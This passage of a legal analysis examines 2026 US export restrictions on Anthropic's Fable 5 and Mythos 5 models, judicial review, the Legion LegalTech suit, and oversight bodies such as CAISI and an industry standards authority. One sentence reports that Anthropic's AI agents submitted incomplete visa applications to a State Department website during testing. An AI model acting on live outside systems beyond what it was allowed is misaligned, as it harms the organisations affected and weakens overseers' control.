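Section 4817, on emerging and foundational technologies, requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It also lets him use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so he can use an is-informed letter. But subsection (a) requires officials to identify the technology through an interagency process led by the President, in coordination with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and that process must "include a notice and comment period".

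The most natural reading is that officials must take comments and then identify a technology before they restrict it, whether by letter or by regulation. Section 4821 does not change this, because it removes only the APA's comment procedure, not the one in section 4817.

The government has a reasonable argument for more flexibility. Congress required the process to include a comment period, but it didn't require a separate one for each technology or say that comments must come before an interim control. The word "interim" also suggests that Congress expected some controls to come quickly. The department could add that it has already consulted the public. In November 2018 it asked for help identifying emerging technologies, as MassPoint (2018) reported, and its list of candidates included artificial intelligence.

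That consultation is weak support for a letter about Fable 5 because the department asked about AI in general, more than seven years before Anthropic released the model. A congressional commission's later report criticized the department for not producing the lists the law required, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

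Even if comments could wait, section 4817 still requires agencies to identify the technology together. Kessler testified in July that the letter needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That testimony concerned whether other departments had to approve the letter, not whether they had identified the technology beforehand, as the statute requires.

Four House members from both parties asked in a June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it could bypass it. The question was a good one, although the letter cited a paragraph about how strict a control should be, and the comment requirement is in subsection (a)(2)(C).

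The second source of power is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which requires no public comment or interagency identification. It lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use or obtain an item. The problem is that the regulation concerns certain countries, but the restriction covers all foreign nationals. Because the regulation also covers diversion, Lutnick could argue that a user in Britain might pass the model's answers to China. But that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to spies. Mayer Brown considers a license requirement this broad unprecedented.

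Relying on section 4817 also subjected the government to a limit that may favor Anthropic. The section forbids the Secretary to control technology described in the part of IEEPA that bars controls on "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Harvard Law Review notes the bar in IEEPA but treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, the Secretary could not use section 4817 to restrict them. No court has decided whether they do.

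### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both sources of power let the department control exports and similar transfers, so the letter also depends on what Anthropic transfers when a foreign user asks Fable 5 a question. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers in the United States.

Rozenshtein compares three things that the government might have been trying to control:

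| What the government controls | Is it an export? | Whom would the control affect? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if Anthropic sends them abroad or shares them with a foreign national | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who get such answers |
| All access to the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

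Lutnick chose the broadest option, which also had the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules when the customer did not receive the software itself. The opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to pass it if the department could already control remote access.

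The export rules also favor Anthropic. A company makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

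The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a company asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities in this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, it matters less that the weights never move. But this would justify limits on mass querying better than a ban on one Canadian programmer. The argument also resembles the object code problem, where the department decided that the possibility of reverse engineering did not make every transfer a release.

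The government could also argue that the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

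A narrower letter would have had firmer legal support. Another part of the export regulations restricts services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence, even when nothing crosses a border. The department could have used that part to forbid Anthropic from serving such users in China or Russia, but not to cut off every foreign national.

In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, so it now claims at least some power over remote use. But renting a chip for months to train a model is different from asking a finished model a question.

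### Which claims can a court still hear?

Since the APA's right to judicial review does not apply, a challenger has to argue that the department acted outside its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Lawyers call action outside an agency's powers *ultra vires*. The D.C. Circuit reviews other exempt bodies for such action too. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes a case in which the court used this review to make the Postal Service follow its own statute. But these claims are hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that a challenger must show more than an ordinary mistake about what the law means. The agency must have acted entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

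The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how this works for export controls. The department had put a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region on its restricted list, accusing it of using forced labor. The mill denied the charge and argued that the 2018 Act did not allow listings over human rights. The court refused to suspend the listing because the mill was unlikely to show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. According to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd*, the Act gives the department broad power to take other actions needed to carry it out.

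Some arguments against the June letter fit this test better than others. The claim about hosted access might succeed in an ordinary case, where a court would choose the better reading of "export". Under the stricter test, the government needs only a reading that is not clearly wrong, and the distillation argument might be enough. The claim about the missing comment period is stronger because the statute says the process "shall" include one, but the government could answer that Congress did not expressly prohibit interim controls without one. The claim about informational materials fits the test best in form, because the statute says the Secretary "may not" control them, but a court would have to accept an untested view of what a model is.

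Constitutional claims avoid this test. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing them, and section 4821 does not mention them. A developer could make two such claims:

- **Free speech.** Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system for model access or open weights would be a restraint on speech before it happens, if the First Amendment protects models at all. It would then generally need clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. The June letter had few of these. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export license to publish encryption code, partly because the licensing rules lacked such safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules first, so the ruling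 binds nobody. Mark and Scher themselves think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.
- **Due process.** In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Barack Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit still held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic could argue that it owns its models just as Ralls owned its projects. The government would answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as the Supreme Court held in 1904. That answer works better for customers in London than for Anthropic's employees in California.

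The Constitution could still require some of the procedures that Congress removed from export control, including notice of the evidence and a chance to reply, but it would not require public comment.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic was the obvious plaintiff, but it negotiated instead, and one of its customers went to court. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. On June 23, Legion sued in the federal trial court in Washington, asking a judge to set the directive aside, and said it would also seek an emergency order against enforcement.

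A customer who sues must show that the government caused its loss and that a court order would fix it. The government could have argued that Anthropic chose to disable the models for Americans, since the letter restricted only foreign nationals. But some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the letter applied to them directly. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Legion also alleged in its complaint that Anthropic had taken no independent action and had complied under threat. An American customer with no foreign staff would have had a weaker case, and a foreign customer abroad would have had trouble raising constitutional claims.

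According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA. Section 4821 was a serious obstacle to the APA claim, but the claims about statutory power were more promising because Legion could bring them without the APA.

No court has decided whether the letter was legal. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, a week after Legion sued. Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

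It is also unclear whether the case had become moot, meaning that a court could no longer give Legion any useful relief. The government could have argued that there was no directive left to set aside. But a defendant usually cannot end a case by stopping the conduct that led to it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the evidence it had at the time. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the promise did not show that officials would not do the same thing again.

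Lutnick promised even less in his June 30 letter. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by Legion's lawyers, he reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Legion would have had a fair argument for continuing its case, though a judge might have found the risk of a second shutdown too speculative. A company in Legion's position also has little reason to keep paying lawyers once it has its tools back. The government can therefore impose a short restriction, lift it before a court rules, and leave unsettled whether it has the power to impose another.

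### Are comment periods too slow for AI?

Mark and Scher make the most detailed case that ordinary rulemaking cannot keep up with AI. Before an agency publishes an important proposal, the White House's regulatory office can review it for up to 90 days. The agency then takes comments for 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule. The White House can review the final version for another 90 days. These periods total 210 to 240 days for a typical rule and 360 for a complex one, not counting the time to draft the rule or read the comments.

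They say Congress "can and should" override the White House review. They also note that Congress can waive notice and comment, and they think the exemptions for military functions, foreign affairs and emergencies could cover many AI rules even without a waiver.

Their figures support cutting the White House review much more than cutting public comment. The two reviews can take 180 of the 210 to 240 days needed for a typical rule, which is at least three-quarters of the total. Removing them would save more time than removing the comment period, and the public could still comment. The President could do this without Congress, because an executive order requires the reviews.

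An agency does not need to take public comments before ordering a developer to hold back one dangerous model. The objection that public comment is too slow therefore applies only to general thresholds, which an agency can write before an emergency.

If a threshold is too urgent to delay, the agency can issue an interim rule and take comments while it is in force. The Commerce Department did this in January 2020 for AI software that finds objects in satellite images, publishing a rule that took effect the same day and giving the public 60 days to comment. It placed the software in a temporary category for newly controlled items, where controls normally lapse after a year unless the department extends them or makes them permanent. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models once the department has decided which technical features concern it.

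Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that private letters often lead to public rules. In August 2022 the department sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter restricting sales of its best AI chips to China. Six weeks later it published a rule for the whole industry and asked for comments. After the June letters, by contrast, Anthropic's competitors still had no published rule to follow.

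Comments on an interim rule have less influence because officials have already committed themselves, and the agency may not answer them at all. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office looked at 77 major rules on which agencies had asked for comments only after issuing the final version, and found that in 26 cases the agency never responded to the comments or issued a follow-up rule. Congress could fix much of this by making an interim AI rule expire after a set period, such as six months, unless the agency had answered the significant comments.

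The government can also give its full reasons later, within limits. An official who has to stop a release immediately can still write a page stating the danger, the evidence and the legal power, and a fuller explanation could follow within days. The June 26 letter to Anthropic fell short of this. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. This explained why he was lifting part of the restriction, but not why he had imposed it.

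The four House members had already listed most of what a later explanation should cover: the factual basis for the danger, the technical tests, whether other public models could do the same things, and what would have to change before the restriction ended. They gave the department eight days to answer.

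## Do these duties bind new government bodies?

These duties bind a new body if it has legal power of its own. The APA has no exemption for new agencies, so a new agency must explain its decisions and take comments on its rules in the same cases as an older one. But a new body has no earlier decisions, regulations or practices that people can hold it to, and a body that only advises the President probably falls outside the APA. Both problems affect the bodies that now deal with frontier models.

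### Young agencies in court

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was two years old when it lost *International Harvester* (1973), a dispute over whether to give carmakers an extra year to meet emission limits. President Richard Nixon had assembled the agency from parts of other departments in December 1970. Carmakers told EPA that no test car had met the 1975 limits after 50,000 miles, and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available. EPA relied instead on a formula that adjusted the test results for expected improvements, and some of the adjusted results met the limits.

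The D.C. Circuit did not relax its standard of review for EPA, even though the agency was new. EPA granted the extra year that April, and in June the court sent back its dust limits in *Portland Cement*. Two of the leading cases on how agencies must handle technical evidence therefore involve an agency less than three years old.

A predecessor's assurances can also bind a new agency. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and moved enforcement of a mortgage law to it from the housing department. In 2015 the bureau's director ordered the lender PHH to pay about $109 million over its dealings with mortgage insurers. The housing department had told lenders that such dealings were lawful if the insurers paid a fair price. A D.C. Circuit panel threw out the order in 2016, partly because the bureau could not punish PHH for relying on that assurance, and the full court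 kept this part of the ruling in 2018. If Congress moved model review from the Commerce Department to a new agency, developers could similarly cite what Commerce had told them, at least to contest a penalty for past conduct.

### What a new body lacks

Nobody can invoke the rule that an agency must explain a change of position against a new agency with no predecessor, because there is no earlier position to change. If the agency holds back a model for completing 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks, it must justify the hold, but it does not have to explain why an earlier model was treated differently.

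A new body may also have no regulations of its own to break. The duty of agencies to follow their own regulations comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. He alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included his name. The regulations left the decision to the Board's judgment, and the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the result while those regulations remained in force. Accardi got a hearing on his allegation but lost in 1955 because the evidence showed that the Board had reached its own decision.

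Judge Lin applied the same idea when she faulted the Department of War for letting the wrong under secretary assess Anthropic. She could do so only because a department regulation specified which under secretary was responsible. Courts enforce internal manuals much less readily than published regulations. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a 13-volume handbook for Social Security staff had no legal force.

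Older agencies also have career staff who know the usual procedures, and outsiders notice when the agency stops following them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government set up under another name in 2023, inherits these practices from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST dates from 1901 and routinely asks for comments on drafts of voluntary guidance. CAISI took comments on a guide to benchmark tests until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August, NIST (2026) gave people 60 days to comment on another document about AI testing.

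The center kept the custom even after its name changed. In September President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November that the center would take comments on another draft until February 22, 2027. The 90-day comment period for this best-practices document is three times as long as the one the Commerce Department gave the public in 2024 for a reporting rule that would have bound developers.

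### New claims of power

Courts are more suspicious when a body claims a power that nobody has used before. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended 40 years of deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. A new body enforcing a new statute can adopt its view early but has no record of keeping to it, and a new body relying on an old statute can meet neither condition.

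The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The justices are more skeptical when an agency has not used such a power before. When they blocked a vaccination rule for large employers in 2022, they noted that the workplace safety agency had not adopted a similar rule in half a century.

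If a new AI office claimed that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it forbid the release of a model, a judge would want to know why nobody had found that power in the statute in 76 years. The office could reply that frontier models did not exist for most of that time, but agencies made similar arguments about the pandemic and mostly lost. Its better argument is national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers statute did not authorize tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

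These doctrines restrain only a body that claims to have power. Officials who expect to lose an argument about their authority can instead ask a developer to cooperate, without issuing an order. Stricter review of formal powers may therefore have encouraged the informal methods the government used in the summer of 2026.

### Three theories of unwritten constraint

Legal scholars disagree about how much of administrative law depends on habit. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule give habit the smallest role. Their article *The Morality of Administrative Law* (2018) builds on the philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, including deciding everything case by case, keeping rules secret, changing them constantly, and enforcing something other than what was announced. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that many doctrines with little basis in the APA's text, such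 as the *Accardi* rule, guard against these failures.

On Fuller's theory, a new body owes the public clear, published rules from its first day. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models would plainly fail that standard. But courts rarely make an agency write rules. In 1947, the Supreme Court upheld the second *Chenery* order and left agencies largely free to develop policy case by case. Judges have the least to enforce against a body that announces no rules, even though such a body does worst by Fuller's standard.

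No statute expressly stops the President from firing members of the Securities and Exchange Commission over policy, but for decades lawyers and politicians treated them as protected. In *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), Vermeule attributes this to conventions, unwritten norms that officials follow because they feel obliged to or fear the political reaction. A new body has no such conventions to protect it, so a president risks little political backlash by interfering with it.

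Events at CAISI fit this prediction. In April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But being older gives an agency only limited protection. In January 2025 Trump fired two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was almost 60 years old and whose statute also has no provision on removal.

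In *Internal Administrative Law* (2017), Gillian Metzger and Kevin Stack argue that manuals, delegations of authority and sign-off procedures restrain officials even when no court would enforce them. A new body could write such rules within weeks, for example by forbidding staff from holding a model's release without a signed test report. The rules would work only if staff expected to follow them, which is more likely if they come from an agency with strong procedures. Metzger and Stack also complain that courts discourage internal rules by treating binding ones as regulations that needed public comment, as happened to EPA in *Appalachian Power*. A cautious new body might therefore decide that it is safer not to write internal rules.

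A comparison with Britain suggests that CAISI's main problem is not that it is new, and that funding and access to political leaders may partly make up for a lack of tradition. The UK's AI Security Institute is about the same age and also has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer reports that it appears to have more influence within its government. It has almost six times CAISI's funding, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none.

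Abiri would put AI rule-setting in institutions that people already regard as authoritative. That favors an established agency over a temporary one but doesn't settle which established agency. Choosing the National Security Agency (NSA) brings a long tradition of secrecy into the rule-setting.

### The bodies now involved

The table summarizes the position of CAISI, of the NSA-led group that designs the classified benchmark, and of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026.

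| Body | Legal basis | Power to bind developers | Duty to publish | Exposure to courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A Commerce Department decision; no statute of its own | None; it tests models by agreement | No general duty to publish assessments; must answer freedom of information requests | Low, unless another agency relies on its tests |
| NSA-led group | Executive Order 14409 | None directly; the NSA director designates covered models, but review is voluntary | None for the benchmark; a 1959 law also shields the NSA's activities | Low, unless officials attach consequences to a designation |
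| Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement and a charter | None announced; its members' agencies have powers | None announced | Very low; it is probably not an agency |

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). In June the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing such assessments. Unnamed people told the *Wall Street Journal* that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had ordered the halt while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, though CAISI would keep testing models internally. Hindustan Times reprinted the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

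The report is probably accurate. The White House spokeswoman did not deny it, and Transformer later stated it as fact, though it may have relied on the same sources. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

But the halt was either brief or partial. On July 23, six weeks after the newspaper's report, CAISI and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the assessment did not name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale released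 a chemistry benchmark in October, produced through a partnership with the center.

No law appears to have prevented the halt, and none would stop officials from publishing only the results they like. An assessment that shows a Chinese model far behind is easy to approve. A report that an American model is dangerous, or that officials exaggerated its danger, would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

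CAISI's lack of authority also matters when other officials cite it to justify their decisions. Kessler, the export control chief, told Congress that CAISI had done the analysis behind the June restrictions. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which followed a struggle among senior officials and advisers. In an ordinary APA case, a judge could compare the department's explanation with what CAISI had written, but the export control exemption prevented that here.

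#### The NSA-led benchmarking group

The benchmarking group is new, but the NSA dates from 1952 and is an agency under the APA, so a court could in principle review the NSA director's designation of a covered frontier model. The obstacle is that designation has no stated legal consequence.

That could change if another agency began to act on the designations. In *Bennett v. Spear*, ranchers challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on protecting endangered fish. The opinion was formally just advice to the agency that ran a reservoir, but the Supreme Court treated it as final action because that agency risked penalties if it ignored the advice. If the Commerce Department required an export license for every model the NSA director designated, a developer could argue that the designation was final too. The export control exemption would not obviously cover the NSA's part in the decision, though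 the government would surely claim it did.

A voluntary framework can also gain legal effect without any order. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the accepted standard of care. Someone injured in a cyberattack might sue a developer that skipped the review, arguing that a careful company would have joined. A jury could then hold the developer to a framework that the public had never seen.

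#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the force on Truth Social, his social media platform. His post did not indicate what authority or oversight duties the force would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief; and Emil Michael, whose memorandum against Anthropic was rejected by Judge Lin in August. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and former AI czar David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

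The force has 120 days, but reports differ on when they started. MeriTalk counts from October 4, which would end the period on February 1, 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts from October 15, when the force adopted its charter, which would end it on February 12. Anthropic waited roughly 170 days for its final judgment in California, so the force would probably disband before a court could finish a case against it.

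A court would probably also find that it is not an agency. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that President Ronald Reagan's deregulation task force, which Vice President George H. W. Bush led and which included several cabinet members, was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it had no substantial authority independent of the President. That act's definition of an agency is at least as broad as the APA's.

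A temporary body can lose this protection if it starts giving orders. In March 2025, a federal judge found that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting unit, was probably an agency because it appeared to be cutting programs and staff itself. In June, the Supreme Court narrowed the plaintiffs' fact-finding and wrote that a body's "ability to persuade" does not make it an agency.

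The force has so far stayed close to that line. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, Clayton said that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organizations and prevent a repetition, MeriTalk reported. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders also warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". Yet the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The APA probably does not apply to Clayton's words to Anthropic if they were a request, but if they were an order, he would need legal power to issue it.

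Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, CNA reported, so enforcement would come from agencies outside the force that have long-established duties. A company could defend itself in any case they brought, but it usually can't challenge the decision to start one. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the commission's complaint against an oil company was not final agency action. Ferguson leads both the FTC and the force's committee on law enforcement, so a developer has good reason to listen to him before any case begins.

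The public's role is equally informal. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but nothing obliges it to answer them. A 1972 law on advisory committees normally requires public notice and open meetings when a committee includes outsiders. Sacks and Rice's involvement may not trigger the law, because the D.C. Circuit held in a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or veto.

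The public may have a better chance to participate in the report on AI risk that the force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability, according to Gold. The council has members from outside government, so the 1972 law should apply to its meetings, although officials can close them to discuss classified material.

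### Writing the procedures first

New bodies may be easier to constrain than old ones, because Congress can set their procedures before habits form. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislators use procedures to keep an agency responsive to the interests that backed its creation. An established agency has more staff and allies to resist new procedures than a proposed one does.

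The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is evidence for this view. Its founding statute required it to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules, consult panels of small businesses before proposing some of them, and review each major rule within five years. A council of other financial regulators can veto its rules. Congress can impose similar duties on a committee. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* requires a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI to meet at least every three months, and requires a report on its findings to reach the defense committees by January 31, 2027. These duties are owed to Congress rather than the public, but no one outside the White House can demand as much of the Super Intelligence Force.

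Founding procedures can also keep an agency from doing its job. The 1972 law that created the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally required it to invite outsiders to draft safety standards before it could write its own. The process was slow and produced few standards, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1981. The bodies dealing with frontier models have the opposite problem. The executive branch created all of them, so no founding statute sets their procedures. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, the Hindustan Times reported.

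The contrary view therefore works better as advice to Congress than as a description of the present. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law. According to Transformer, it would let the center continue its current work with more stability and slightly more money. If so, the bill would protect CAISI from abolition but leave it as easy to silence as it was in June. Michelle De Mooy, writing for Tech Policy Press, suggests stronger terms for any body that reviews models. The body would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. If it failed to report, Congress or an inspector general would have to be notified, and repeated failures would end its authority unless Congress renewed it.

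An administration could also bind a new body by regulation, without waiting for Congress. In 1973 the Attorney General issued a regulation protecting the independence of the new office of the Watergate special prosecutor. In 1974, in *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court relied on *Accardi* to hold that the regulation had the force of law until someone revoked it, so the prosecutor could go to court for the President's tapes.

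The Commerce Department could use the same method for CAISI, with a regulation requiring it to publish an unclassified summary of every assessment within, say, 60 days. The APA does not require public comment on rules about an agency's own procedure, so the department could probably adopt this one quickly. It could repeal the regulation just as quickly, and a researcher who sued over a missing summary might struggle to show a legal injury. But a White House official who wanted to stop publication could no longer do it with a private instruction, because the department would have to revoke the regulation publicly in the Federal Register.

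## Do these duties bind industry-run bodies and developers?

The APA does not bind private standards bodies or AI developers. Congress can impose similar duties on a private regulator by requiring a government agency to approve the regulator's rules and review its decisions. It has done this for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body without government oversight, so it would have almost none of FINRA's duties.

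### The proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14) called for a US body that would test the most capable models before release. Industry would provide most of the money, and the government would oversee the work. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, whether open or closed and whatever country it came from.

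At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests about every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis did not mention public comment, written reasons or appeals.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that would have the power, from its first day, to block a release.

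Bloomberg reported on July 17 that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* says the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and notes reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. A draft executive order then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

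OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but the companies have not said how it would enforce anything (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They had not announced a launch by early December.

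李 reports that the companies expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover those developers later. Some people in the industry worry that the body will become a barrier to entry. The three founders would write the definition of a frontier model, and a rival might learn that it was covered only after the founders had settled the tests.

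### How the government supervises FINRA

FINRA is a private, nonprofit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The APA and the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to FINRA, and courts have usually held that the Constitution's due process clause does not apply to it directly. Its duties come mainly from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended.

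Section 19(b) of the Exchange Act requires FINRA to file each proposed rule with the SEC, along with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Section 553 of the APA uses the same phrase for final rules. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes written comments. It must approve the rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and must reject it otherwise.

The SEC has 45 days after publication to decide on a proposed FINRA rule, and can extend this to 90. If it is considering a rejection, it must give its grounds and let FINRA and others respond, and the process can then take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

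People who object to an SEC approval can challenge it in court, where the SEC has to defend its own reasoning. In *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017), the SEC had approved a plan by the Options Clearing Corporation, another self-regulatory organization, to raise capital from the exchanges that owned it and pay them dividends. The D.C. Circuit sent the approval back because the SEC had accepted the corporation's analysis without checking it. The SEC reconsidered the plan and rejected it in 2019. An agency overseeing an AI standards body would similarly have to examine a benchmark itself instead of just trusting the developers who designed it.

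The Exchange Act also requires FINRA, when it disciplines a member, to bring specific charges, let the member answer them, keep a record, and explain in writing what the member did, which rule it broke and why the penalty is appropriate. The member can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

### One FINRA rule from start to finish

FINRA's Rule 4111 is a useful example for AI because it combines a numerical threshold with decisions about individual companies. FINRA wanted more control over brokerage firms with unusually bad records of complaints and disciplinary cases. It reviews a firm if the firm's numbers are much worse than those of similar-sized firms, and can then require the firm to set aside money that it cannot spend without permission.

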